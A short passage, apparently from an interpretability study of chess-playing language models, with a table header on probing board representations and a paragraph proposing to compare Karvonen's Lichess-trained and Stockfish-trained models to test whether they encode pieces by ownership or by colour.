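| Replace attention with a stored state | ownership where the network finds legal moves | colour in the stored state | ownership where the network predicts the move |

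Two of Karvonen's public chess models allow a related comparison without training a new network. Both have 16 layers. He trained one on Lichess games and the other on games in which Stockfish played White at a rating of 3200 against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200. White was usually the stronger player in the Stockfish games, so that network could not predict both sides equally well with exactly the same rules. If shared prediction rules encourage the relative code, the Stockfish model should show a weaker preference for ownership than the Lichess model.
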